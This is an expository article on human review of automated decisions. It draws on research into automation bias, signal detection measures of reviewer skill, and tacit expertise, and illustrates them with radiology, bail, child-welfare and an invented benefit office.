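# Skill, tacit knowledge and attention in the human review of automated decisions

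## What reviewers of automated decisions do, and why it is hard

In human review of automated decisions, people check what a computer system decides or proposes and correct what is wrong. Benefit agencies, insurers, hospitals and software companies all use it. The system may follow fixed rules or may be an artificial intelligence (AI) model trained on past cases. The person who checks the system's decisions is the reviewer, and an override is when the reviewer changes or rejects a decision. Laws in many countries now require human involvement in decisions with serious consequences, which researchers mostly discuss as human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgment, set criteria or the law call for it. The paper measures the effectiveness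 of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm from the system. By that measure, a reviewer who reads every file carefully but stops none of the errors is ineffective.

### Three arrangements

In the most familiar arrangement, no decision takes effect until a reviewer approves it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses caseworkers who receive recommendations from a decision-support tool called Avola. According to the tool's public register, Avola decides nothing automatically and the caseworker has the final say. One participant in the study objected that the register cannot show the conditions under which caseworkers make that final decision. They may be short of time, and each time they depart from the recommendation, they may have to write a justification that quality-assurance staff then check. The study presents these pressures as a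 plausible way for the safeguard to fail, but includes no observations of them at work.

Other organisations let the system act at once and have reviewers check a sample afterwards. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course where 159 students worked through exercises with an AI assistant. Each tutor read at least five logged conversations a week and noted what the assistant had done badly. Over three months the tutors came to find the work repetitive. They also could not tell whether their comments changed anything, and the course team used the comments to update the assistant only once.

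In an appeals process, the people affected choose which decisions are reviewed. If a system refuses someone's benefit claim, that person can ask an official to review the decision, and the official may reverse it. Green (2022) points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that appeals put the burden on individuals after the harm has begun. Many lack the means to appeal or do not know they can, and a remedy may come slowly.

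The arrangements differ in which errors reviewers see. Approval puts every error in front of a reviewer in time to stop it, but requires reading every case. A random sample gives a fair estimate of how often the system is wrong, but does little for the people whose cases nobody read. Appeals mainly bring in errors that hurt someone able to complain, and claimants who are paid too much seldom appeal.

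### Why routine approval is not oversight

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that having a person approve every case is not, on its own, oversight, even though it looks like the strictest of these safeguards. They ask what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision goes out, the person is a "gate", a necessary step in the process. If the decision goes out anyway, but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is a "switch" outside the process. Baum and Laux consider these two roles different in kind, although a well-known scale of automation puts them at adjacent levels. At level five the computer acts if a human approves, and at level six it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time.

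On this view, oversight requires more than being in a position to stop a decision. An overseer must be systematically prepared for the role, consciously monitor what the system does, and be able to intervene in ways that substantially reduce the risk. A clerk who clicks "approve" on every case only supplies an input the process needs to run. Because the clerk would click whether or not anyone had thought about the case, the approval is no evidence that the clerk would have challenged a wrong decision.

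Someone who must approve every case can also act as an overseer, but Baum and Laux see a conflict in combining the roles, because a person whose action keeps the work moving has less distance from it. They suggest adding an independent overseer at another level of the organisation, or designing the system to reveal disagreements between the reviewer and an independent benchmark. Gaube and colleagues describe such levels in radiology. A radiologist corrects an AI-written report for one patient, a system designer watches for a gradual decline in performance across many patients, and a compliance officer can order the hospital to have the model retrained.

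Baum and Laux acknowledge that part of this is a proposal about how to use words, and a manager may reasonably go on calling the approving clerk an overseer. Whatever the clerk is called, a count of approvals measures how much work went through, not how many errors anyone stopped.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) similarly argues that a decision is in effect automated when the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision and frequently followed the tool. That alone is weak evidence that they deferred to it, since they would also agree most of the time with a tool that was usually right.

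### Conditions for effective oversight

A reviewer may need more than the position itself. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for effective oversight: power to intervene, access to information, self-control and fitting intentions.

Power to intervene means that the reviewer's action can actually change the system or its effects. A broken stop button fails this condition, and so does an override that nobody downstream acts on. When the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS the group could not change how the algorithm was applied. Access to information means knowing enough about the situation to see that a risk exists and which action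 would reduce it. The knowledge need not be perfect, and how much is enough depends on the task.

Self-control means that the reviewer can decide on a course of action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues include attention under this heading. If watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight is ineffective. Attention therefore depends on how an organisation designs the job as well as on individual effort. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. A recruiter who must invite only the strongest candidates and also correct unfairness in the system's ranking has two aims that can conflict. Accountability may make a reviewer more careful if it means explaining a decision, but a duty to file a report after each override may discourage overrides that the reviewer believes to be right, as in the Avola scenario.

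On Sterz and colleagues' account, a person with power, information and self-control is also morally responsible for the outcome. A reviewer who lacked any of the three is not a fair target for blame when an error gets through. Sterz and colleagues derive these conditions by argument, drawing on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much a given setting needs.

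### Automation bias

Even a reviewer who starts with all four tends to lean on the system. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag. A reviewer who confirms a refusal even though the payslips in the file contradict it makes an error of commission. One who passes a faulty claim because no warning appeared on the screen makes an error of omission.

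Skitka's *Automation*, a 1990s report for NASA, describes a much-cited experiment in which 80 students used a flight simulator, keeping a symbol on target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen, and 23.1% followed all six.

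Overestimating the aid's reliability does not explain the result, because the students guessed that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. They also did better overall with the aid, giving 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 without it. The aid improved their responses to the many events it handled correctly and worsened their responses to the few it got wrong, which are the cases a reviewer is there to catch. However, the students were also busy with a joystick, so their task was quite different from a caseworker's review of a file.

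Later studies find automation bias in people working with AI, including professionals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that Biro and colleagues had planted. The physicians' result could have causes other than automation bias, since they might have missed the same errors in a colleague's draft.

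Experiments of this kind often measure only errors of commission. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared the US Military Academy with the general public, gave participants no chance to correct anything before they saw advice, so it could not measure errors of omission.

### Monitoring what one no longer practises

Long before these AI studies, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the reviewer's job is badly conceived. She wrote about industrial plants and flight decks, where designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, and physical skills decay without use. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is used less often, and people build it up only by acting and seeing the result. An operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore be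 a novice again when they have to take over, with something already wrong and the work demanding more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the first people to monitor an automated plant relied on skills from their years of manual control, which their successors would never have.

Bainbridge's other argument is that the monitoring itself is "an impossible task". An organisation installs a system because the system decides better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is deciding well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot follow the steps and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. And if human judgment was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why that judgment should prevail when the person and the computer disagree.

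That claim is too strong for office work. A benefit reviewer rarely has to act within seconds, and often has information the system lacks, such as a letter it could not read or a conversation with the claimant. The reviewer also needs only to recognise some of the system's errors, not to outperform it on average. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff had overridden many of the tool's errors. The argument about unused skill applies better to office work, because caseworkers lose practice when they stop deciding claims.

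### What 41 policies assume

Governments have called for people to review automated decisions without looking much into whether they can do the job. Green collected 41 documents that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents on risk-assessment tools in US criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of the 41 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

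Green finds each approach inadequate. An agency can escape a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When judges in several US jurisdictions departed from their risk-assessment tools, they frequently did so to detain defendants the tools had recommended for release. None of the seven documents defines "meaningful" input precisely, but they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree, should understand the system and should weigh all the relevant information. Explaining the system's reasoning is the usual way to help reviewers understand it, but Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

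Green also concludes from this that promising human review makes a faulty system look safe to adopt and shifts the blame to junior staff when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators. Green wants agencies to show evidence that people can perform the proposed oversight, and to win public approval, before they use a system.

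The survey covers the text of policies and did not measure how reviewers work under them. The evidence of failure comes from separate studies, all from 2022 or earlier and many of them experiments with laypeople. That evidence supports the demand that agencies test their reviewers before relying on them, but it does not establish that oversight must fail everywhere, and the Allegheny result is evidence against that claim.

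### Sensitivity and threshold

Any such test needs at least two numbers. The detection rate is the share of the system's wrong decisions that the reviewer catches. The false alarm rate is the share of its right decisions that the reviewer changes or flags. Either rate is misleading on its own, since a reviewer who objects to everything has a perfect detection rate.

The two rates reflect two properties of the reviewer. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong decisions from right ones, regardless of how willing they are to object. The threshold is how much evidence of error the reviewer needs before objecting. Both ideas come from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology concerned with judgments from uncertain evidence. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying the theory to people who check AI outputs. *Beyond Accuracy*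 (2026) describes sensitivity as the distance between sound and flawed work as the checker sees them, and the threshold as the point where the checker draws the line.

Suppose each case gives the reviewer a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong. The strength of this impression follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on 0 for right decisions and on 2 for wrong ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the centres, here 2, is the sensitivity. If the reviewer objects whenever the impression exceeds a threshold of 1, halfway between the centres, the reviewer catches 84% of wrong decisions and misses only those whose impression falls more than one standard deviation below its centre. The reviewer also objects to 16% of right decisions, those whose impression lies more than one standard deviation above its centre. If the same reviewer demands stronger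 evidence and raises the threshold to 2, the detection rate drops to 50% and the false alarm rate to 2.3%.

The calculation also runs backwards, from observed rates to the reviewer's properties. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas, in which z turns a share into the matching number of standard deviations:

- sensitivity = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)
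- threshold, measured from the midpoint = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A reviewer who catches 84% of wrong decisions and objects to 16% of correct ones has z-values of 1 and −1, which give a sensitivity of 2 and a threshold of 0. A reviewer with rates of 50% and 2.3% has z-values of 0 and −2, which give the same sensitivity but a threshold of 1. Someone who saw only the detection rates would send the second reviewer for retraining, but that reviewer's reluctance to object is what needs attention.

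Sensitivity and threshold can change separately. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, and gave some of them suggestions from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The suggestions lowered the amount of evidence people needed before they said the theme was present, but did not significantly change their sensitivity or overall accuracy. People who knew more about such puzzles had higher sensitivity but similar thresholds. All the participants were lay volunteers, so the result is only suggestive for professionals.

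### An example office

In an invented benefit office, an automated system proposes 1,000 decisions a day, of which 40 are wrong. Eight reviewers each have five hours a day for review. If every proposal needs a reviewer's approval, each reviewer gets 125 a day, about five of them wrong, and has 2.4 minutes for each. A generous assumption is that they keep a sensitivity of 2 at that pace.

| How reviewers respond | Wrong decisions caught (of 40) | Right decisions objected to (of 960) | Share of objections that are justified | Share of all 1,000 cases judged correctly |
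|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle threshold | 34 | 154 | 18% | 84% |
| Stricter threshold | 20 | 22 | 48% | 96% |
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | – | 96% |

Reviewers who approve everything are right in 96% of cases. Those who catch half the errors are right just as often, and those who catch 34 of the 40 errors but raise 154 false alarms are right far less often. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of review when most proposals are right. The threshold that suits the office depends on what happens after a reviewer objects. If the case goes to a colleague for a second look, the 154 false alarms use staff time. If the objection takes effect at once, 154 claimants a day get a wrong decision in place of a right one.

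If the office instead let all 1,000 decisions take effect and checked a random 100 afterwards, its reviewers would see about four of the 40 wrong ones. The other 36 would stand unless the claimants appealed.

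## Deciding what a reviewer must know

The calculation for the benefit office assumed that its reviewers had a sensitivity of 2. Real reviewers may have a much lower sensitivity, because a wrong refusal looks like a right one to anyone who does not know the rule it breaks. An organisation can work out what its reviewers need to know by starting from the errors its system makes.

### From errors to knowledge

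The procedure has four steps:

1. List the errors the system makes or could make. Overturned appeals, complaints, earlier overrides and the developer's test results are obvious places to look.
2. For each error, write down what evidence would reveal it and where that evidence is.
3. Name the people who would recognise the evidence if they saw it.
4. If the reviewer cannot see the evidence, add it to the file. If the reviewer would not recognise it, teach the reviewer or give the check to someone else.

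Five kinds of error make a reasonable first list. The system may use wrong input data or misapply a rule to correct data. It may receive a case unlike those it was trained on. It may give worse results for one group of people than for others. Where a language model writes part of the decision, the text may be fluent but false.

In an invented example, a benefit is for people who earn less than 1,400 a month. The system puts a hotel worker's monthly earnings at 1,520 and refuses her claim, and a language model drafts the letter.

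| Error | How it could affect this refusal | Evidence that would reveal it | Who would recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input data | The employer reported a colleague's overtime under her name | Her payslip and bank statement | Anyone who can read a payslip and knows the figure came from the employer |
| Misapplied rule | The system counted all her back pay as earnings for one month | The back-pay line on the payslip, and the rule on back pay | A caseworker who knows the rule |
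| Case unlike the training data | The system estimated her usual pay from a few busy months, as it would for someone with a steady wage | A full year of pay records, and a description of the training data | Someone who knows both seasonal work and the training data |
| Worse results for one group | The system matches records by surname and often merges those of people with very common surnames | Error rates by group across many decisions | An analyst with access to those decisions |
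| Fluent but false text | The letter mentions a request for documents that the office never sent | The office's log of correspondence | Anyone who opens the log |

Even a careful reviewer would miss the back-pay error without knowing how this benefit treats back pay. The worker's March payslip lists 1,180 in ordinary pay and 340 in back pay for the four months from December to March. The rules spread back pay over the months in which the person earned it, which adds 85 to each month. Her March earnings are therefore 1,265, and she qualifies. A reviewer who compares the system's figure with the payslip total will find 1,520 in both places and confirm the refusal.

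The false sentence in the letter is easier to check, because the reviewer only has to look at the log. But a well-written sentence doesn't prompt anyone to look, so the reviewer has to know beforehand that language models produce false sentences that read well.

A reviewer who sees one case at a time is unlikely to find an error that shows up only across many cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a medical example. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge the model's overall record.

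The other tool chose patients for extra care, using past spending on each patient as a measure of how ill they were. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the tool selected too few Black patients. Its predictions of spending were accurate, so someone who checked one patient's score against the spending records would have found nothing wrong. For errors like these, step four means giving the check to an analyst.

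### Four kinds of knowledge

The table mostly calls for knowledge of the subject, such as how the rules treat back pay and how hotels pay seasonal staff. Some of this knowledge shows only in what experienced caseworkers notice, so no written list will include all of it.

Reviewers also need to know the system's typical failures so that they can spend more time on the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose that 50 of the office's 1,000 daily cases involve back pay, and that these 50 contain 20 of the day's 40 wrong decisions. A back-pay case then has a 40% chance of being wrong, compared with about 2% for the other 950. A reviewer who knows this can give back-pay cases more than the average 2.4 minutes, but a reviewer who checks only those cases will miss the other 20 errors.

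General teaching about AI may not supply this knowledge. Sánchez reports a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some received a language model's unaltered suggestions, while others received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases. The physicians who saw the planted errors reasoned less accurately. The course did not fully protect them, but the trial cannot show how much it helped because every physician had taken it.

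A reviewer who has found the back-pay error must then know whether they can reverse the refusal themselves, and whom to tell that the system may be misreading back pay in other cases. The EDPS notes that people hesitate to override a system when they fear the consequences of being wrong, or when they feel unqualified to question its handling of specialised data. Putting reviewers' powers in writing reduces the fear of these consequences only if reviewers believe that managers will support them.

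The remaining kind of knowledge is facts about the person that the system never saw. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare claimant whose hardship appears in no document, or whose income records conflict with the income they declared. It recommends that systems detect such cases and pass them to a person, but warns organisations not to assume that the systems will do so. These facts differ from case to case, so nobody can teach them to a reviewer in advance, but the reviewer can learn which kinds of facts the system lacks and how to get them, for instance by telephoning the claimant.

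### Experience and wrong advice

An organisation might hope that appointing experienced people will save it from having to decide what a reviewer must know. Several experiments, most of them in radiology, have tested whether experience protects reviewers from wrong advice.

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports the 2023 mammogram experiment that the EDPS cites. The radiologists rated each image on a standard scale while seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten of these supplied ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

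*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) studied readers using a commercial system that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans. Nine readers, three at each of three levels of experience, read 20 scans with and without the marks, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the system had marked something that was not an aneurysm.

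| Readers' experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right (Dratsch and colleagues) | Ratings correct when the suggestion was wrong (Dratsch and colleagues) | Reader certain that a wrongly marked spot was not an aneurysm, without AI (Kim and colleagues) | The same, with AI (Kim and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Middle | 81.3% | 24.8% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
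| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Experience helped in both studies, but in the mammography study even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez cautions against applying these figures to hospitals. The suggestions did not come from a real system, nearly a third of the later ones were wrong, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

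The aneurysm study had only three readers at each level, so its finding that the most experienced were unaffected is tentative. The least experienced also benefited from the system, finding every aneurysm with it and 69% without it. However, they recommended follow-up scans for 21 of the 30 wrongly marked spots, compared with 9 without AI. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that, for legal reasons, they would feel compelled to follow up a mark even if they doubted it, a pressure that more knowledge of arteries would not remove.

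Experience may protect less well against errors of omission. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. They judged 60 cases without AI, then the same cases with it six weeks later. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. On healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, they correctly cleared 39% with the AI, compared with 21% without it. The study deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop in detection may not carry over to ordinary screening.

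It is also unclear how much of this is specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. By contrast, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) found that second readers were more willing to overturn a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI than when it came from a person, and the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% versus 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms.

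Reviewers might still learn from results that a system is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with physicians who averaged more than ten years' experience. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time, decided whether to give each a fictitious drug, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label.

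The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of those labelled less sensitive. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, giving it 69.5 for the highly sensitive group and 51 for the less sensitive group. The correct answer was 50 for both. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct answer was 0. The physicians' average ratings were 67.6 for the highly sensitive group and 47.2 for the less sensitive group.

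Part of the trouble is that following the labels distorted what the physicians saw. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, a physician would see about 19 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive recover, and about 14 of the 30 others. The label looks right, but the gap comes entirely from the physician's own choices about whom to treat. To discover the error, the physician had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group. A benefit reviewer who opens only the files that the system marks as doubtful can be misled in the same way. All the errors this reviewer finds will be in marked files, which makes the marks look reliable.

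Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease or the patients and nobody had told them that the system was untested. That explains their treatment decisions better than their ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

### What people who override well know

Studies of real decisions give some idea of which knowledge helps reviewers. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode its recommendation in 18% of cases.

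Defendants released by a lenient judge will commit more misconduct than those released by a strict one, whatever the judges' skill. The economists therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, which removes differences in threshold and leaves differences in sensitivity. Because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, the economists estimated it using the near-random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom released almost everyone.

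By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion, and the other 10% did better. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random, although the standard error is 14 percentage points.

Neither years on the bench nor how often judges overrode the algorithm predicted which judges did well. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. Better and weaker judges used the algorithm's inputs, such as prior arrests, in much the same way. When Angelova and colleagues built models to imitate each group from those inputs alone, the two models performed almost identically. The better judges outperformed their model, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The two groups therefore seem to differ in how they used information that the algorithm did not have.

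In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better judges reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding whether to require bail money, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic facts, above all race. Court records show that the weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although these facts did little to predict risk. They also released fewer people for several shifts after a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The better judges' release rates did not change significantly after such cases.

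These comparisons are only suggestive, because the estimates for individual judges are imprecise and the survey was small. The better judges also ordered supervision and treatment for drug or alcohol problems more often, so some of the lower misconduct among people they released may have come from that help rather than from better predictions. For anyone listing what reviewers must know, the study is a warning that facts the system never saw improve decisions only if the reviewer knows which of them matter.

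Staff at a child-welfare hotline did better when their tool malfunctioned. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies the screeners in Allegheny County, who decide which calls about possible neglect or abuse to investigate. Green counts their overrides in favour of human review. From August 2016 a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, and they needed a supervisor's approval to drop a case if its score for risk of removal from the home was among the highest. For some time a fault fed wrong values, often zeros, into the calculation, making some scores too high or too low.

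Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent for investigation almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families offered services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases. Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. When the displayed score meant they needed approval to drop a case, they sent 66% of cases for investigation. Among the cases in this group whose correct score would not have required approval, they sent 57%.

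De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the screeners could still hear the call and open the original records, which held the correct values, and that they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The screeners could have reached a different decision from their own reading of the evidence, without noticing that a score was wrong. The study used past cases, so it could not test either explanation or show whether screeners hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

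The screeners' success is consistent with the judges' failure because the two tasks differ. A reviewer can detect a faulty calculation by checking the record that holds the correct value. A bail algorithm that works as designed will still be wrong about some defendants, and often nothing in the file shows which ones. The judges mostly decided from a short report before a hearing of under five minutes. Most benefit refusals are more like the hotline's faulty scores, because a payslip or a rule can show that the decision is wrong.

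### Subject experts, oversight specialists and teams

An organisation can assign review to subject experts or to specialists trained to find the failures of AI systems. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops that show what subject experts lack. Psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student answers in their own fields, with a sample solution available. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each.

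Many participants began by checking every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for points that the system had awarded without good reason, or to concentrate on borderline grades. To do that, they wanted to know what the system was good and bad at and how it arrived at a grade. They also wanted a clearer idea of their responsibilities. They knew the subject, but not the system's typical failures or their own powers and procedures. These are the participants' own accounts of what they needed, so we cannot tell from them how many more errors the participants would have caught with this knowledge.

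An oversight specialist in the benefit office would have the opposite gap. They would know to compare error rates between groups and to distrust fluent text, but could approve the back-pay refusal because the totals match. None of these studies gave subject experts and specialists the same task, so the choice between them has to rest on the list of errors. For the hotel worker's refusal, a caseworker could recognise the evidence for four of the five errors if someone had explained the training data and how language models tend to behave. Only the error affecting people with common surnames needs an analyst. This is a reason to start with caseworkers, teach them how the system fails, and have an analyst examine decisions in bulk.

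A team of this kind works only if its members pass on what they find and someone acts on it, which seldom happened with the statistics tutors' comments. A caseworker who corrects the hotel worker's refusal helps one claimant. If the caseworker also tells the analyst, the analyst can search past refusals for cases involving back pay and find other people the system wrongly turned down, including those who never appealed.

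## Recognising the tacit part of a reviewer's skill

An experienced caseworker may sense that a refusal is wrong before finding the payslip that proves it. An organisation has to decide how far to trust that skill and how much of it to write down.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. His example was recognising a face. Most people can pick out a friend in a large crowd but can't say how they do it. Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit.

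The sociologist Harry Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why it is not written down. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could write down but have not, perhaps because nobody asked or because they assumed that everyone knew. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as a cyclist's ability to balance without knowing the physics. Reading the physics would not help a learner to stay upright. Collective tacit knowledge is shared by a community. Cycling in traffic, for example, takes a sense of what drivers in that city expect, which differs elsewhere and changes over time, so people can keep up with it only by taking part.

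A benefit office has all three kinds of tacit knowledge. Its caseworkers may know that a certain hotel chain always reports wages a month late, and they could pass that on in a one-line note. The ability to spot a document that looks wrong is closer to the cyclist's balance. Knowledge of what counts as a good reason for missing an appointment is collective, and a caseworker who returns after two years away may find that colleagues have become stricter. New reviewers pick up these last two kinds mostly by working alongside experienced ones.

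The anthropologist Charles Goodwin studied how a profession teaches its members to see, which he called "professional vision". On an archaeological dig, a trainee learns to name the colour of soil by holding a sample against a standard chart. A senior archaeologist traces a faint stain in the ground with a trowel, and the trainee begins to see where a wooden post once stood. A caseworker does something similar when they point to a line on a payslip and ask a new colleague what is odd about it.

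### Recognition before comparison

The psychologist Gary Klein studied how fire crew commanders make decisions under time pressure. Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that Klein's team expected the commanders to compare two options, but found that they usually thought of only one. A commander recognised the fire as a familiar type, which brought a plausible action to mind, and then imagined carrying it out. If the action seemed likely to work, the commander went ahead. If it had a flaw, the commander adjusted it, and turned to the next most plausible action only if the adjustment failed.

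A reviewer starts from a different position, because the system has already supplied the option. The reviewer has to recognise when the case does not fit the decision. Kahneman and Klein count this ability to notice an anomaly among the marks of real expertise. They also describe anchoring, which could interfere with it. People who first consider whether the average German car costs more than $100,000 give much higher estimates than people who first consider $30,000, because the high figure brings expensive cars to mind. A proposed refusal may likewise bring to mind facts that support it.

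Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, argue that checking an AI system's work depends less on intuition than on judgement, by which they mean the ability to tell what is going wrong in a particular case and why. They defend a model of skill in which experts in familiar situations act without deliberating. The psychologist Fernand Gobet objects that this model badly underrates analysis and search. Both sides allow for deliberate checking when a case looks unfamiliar, so they differ less about review than they seem to.

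### Cancer at a glance

Radiologists often report that a mammogram looked bad to them before they had found anything wrong with it. Evans, Haygood and colleagues tested this in *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (2016). They showed radiologists each mammogram for half a second and then covered it with an outline of the breast. The radiologists rated how sure they were that the woman should come back for more tests, and marked where they thought the abnormality was.

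When the radiologists saw both breasts of the same woman, their sensitivity (d′) was 1.14. At a middle threshold, they would catch about 72% of cancers and recall about 28% of healthy women. But they did no better than chance when they marked the cancer's location.

Evans and colleagues then looked for the cue. It seems to be something in the fine texture of the whole breast, which neither the radiologists nor the researchers could fully describe. Images that kept only the fine detail worked almost as well as complete ones, while images that kept only the coarse structure gave a sensitivity of 0.26. Radiologists also did better than chance, with a sensitivity of 0.59, when they saw only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other. The cue was not simply a difference between the two breasts, because sensitivity was just as high (1.16) when radiologists saw only one. Their ratings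 also did not track breast density.

In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) included older mammograms that showed no visible sign of cancer, from women who later developed it. The 23 readers again had half a second to view each image. Given one image showing cancer and one normal image, the median reader would rate the cancer image as more abnormal 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the older images, the figure was 55.5%. That is a very small advantage over guessing, although 20 of the 23 readers scored above 50%.

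The ability comes from experience with such images. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, untrained people did no better than chance even with unlimited time. But some of the ability may develop quickly. *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* reports that after brief training, 20 people with no medical background did better than chance on half-second views of tissue samples.

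A glance is still too inaccurate to use as a screening test. In North America, about 0.3% of women screened have breast cancer. Among 1,000 women, a radiologist judging at a glance, with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.14 and a middle threshold, would pick out about two of the three cancers and recall more than 280 healthy women.

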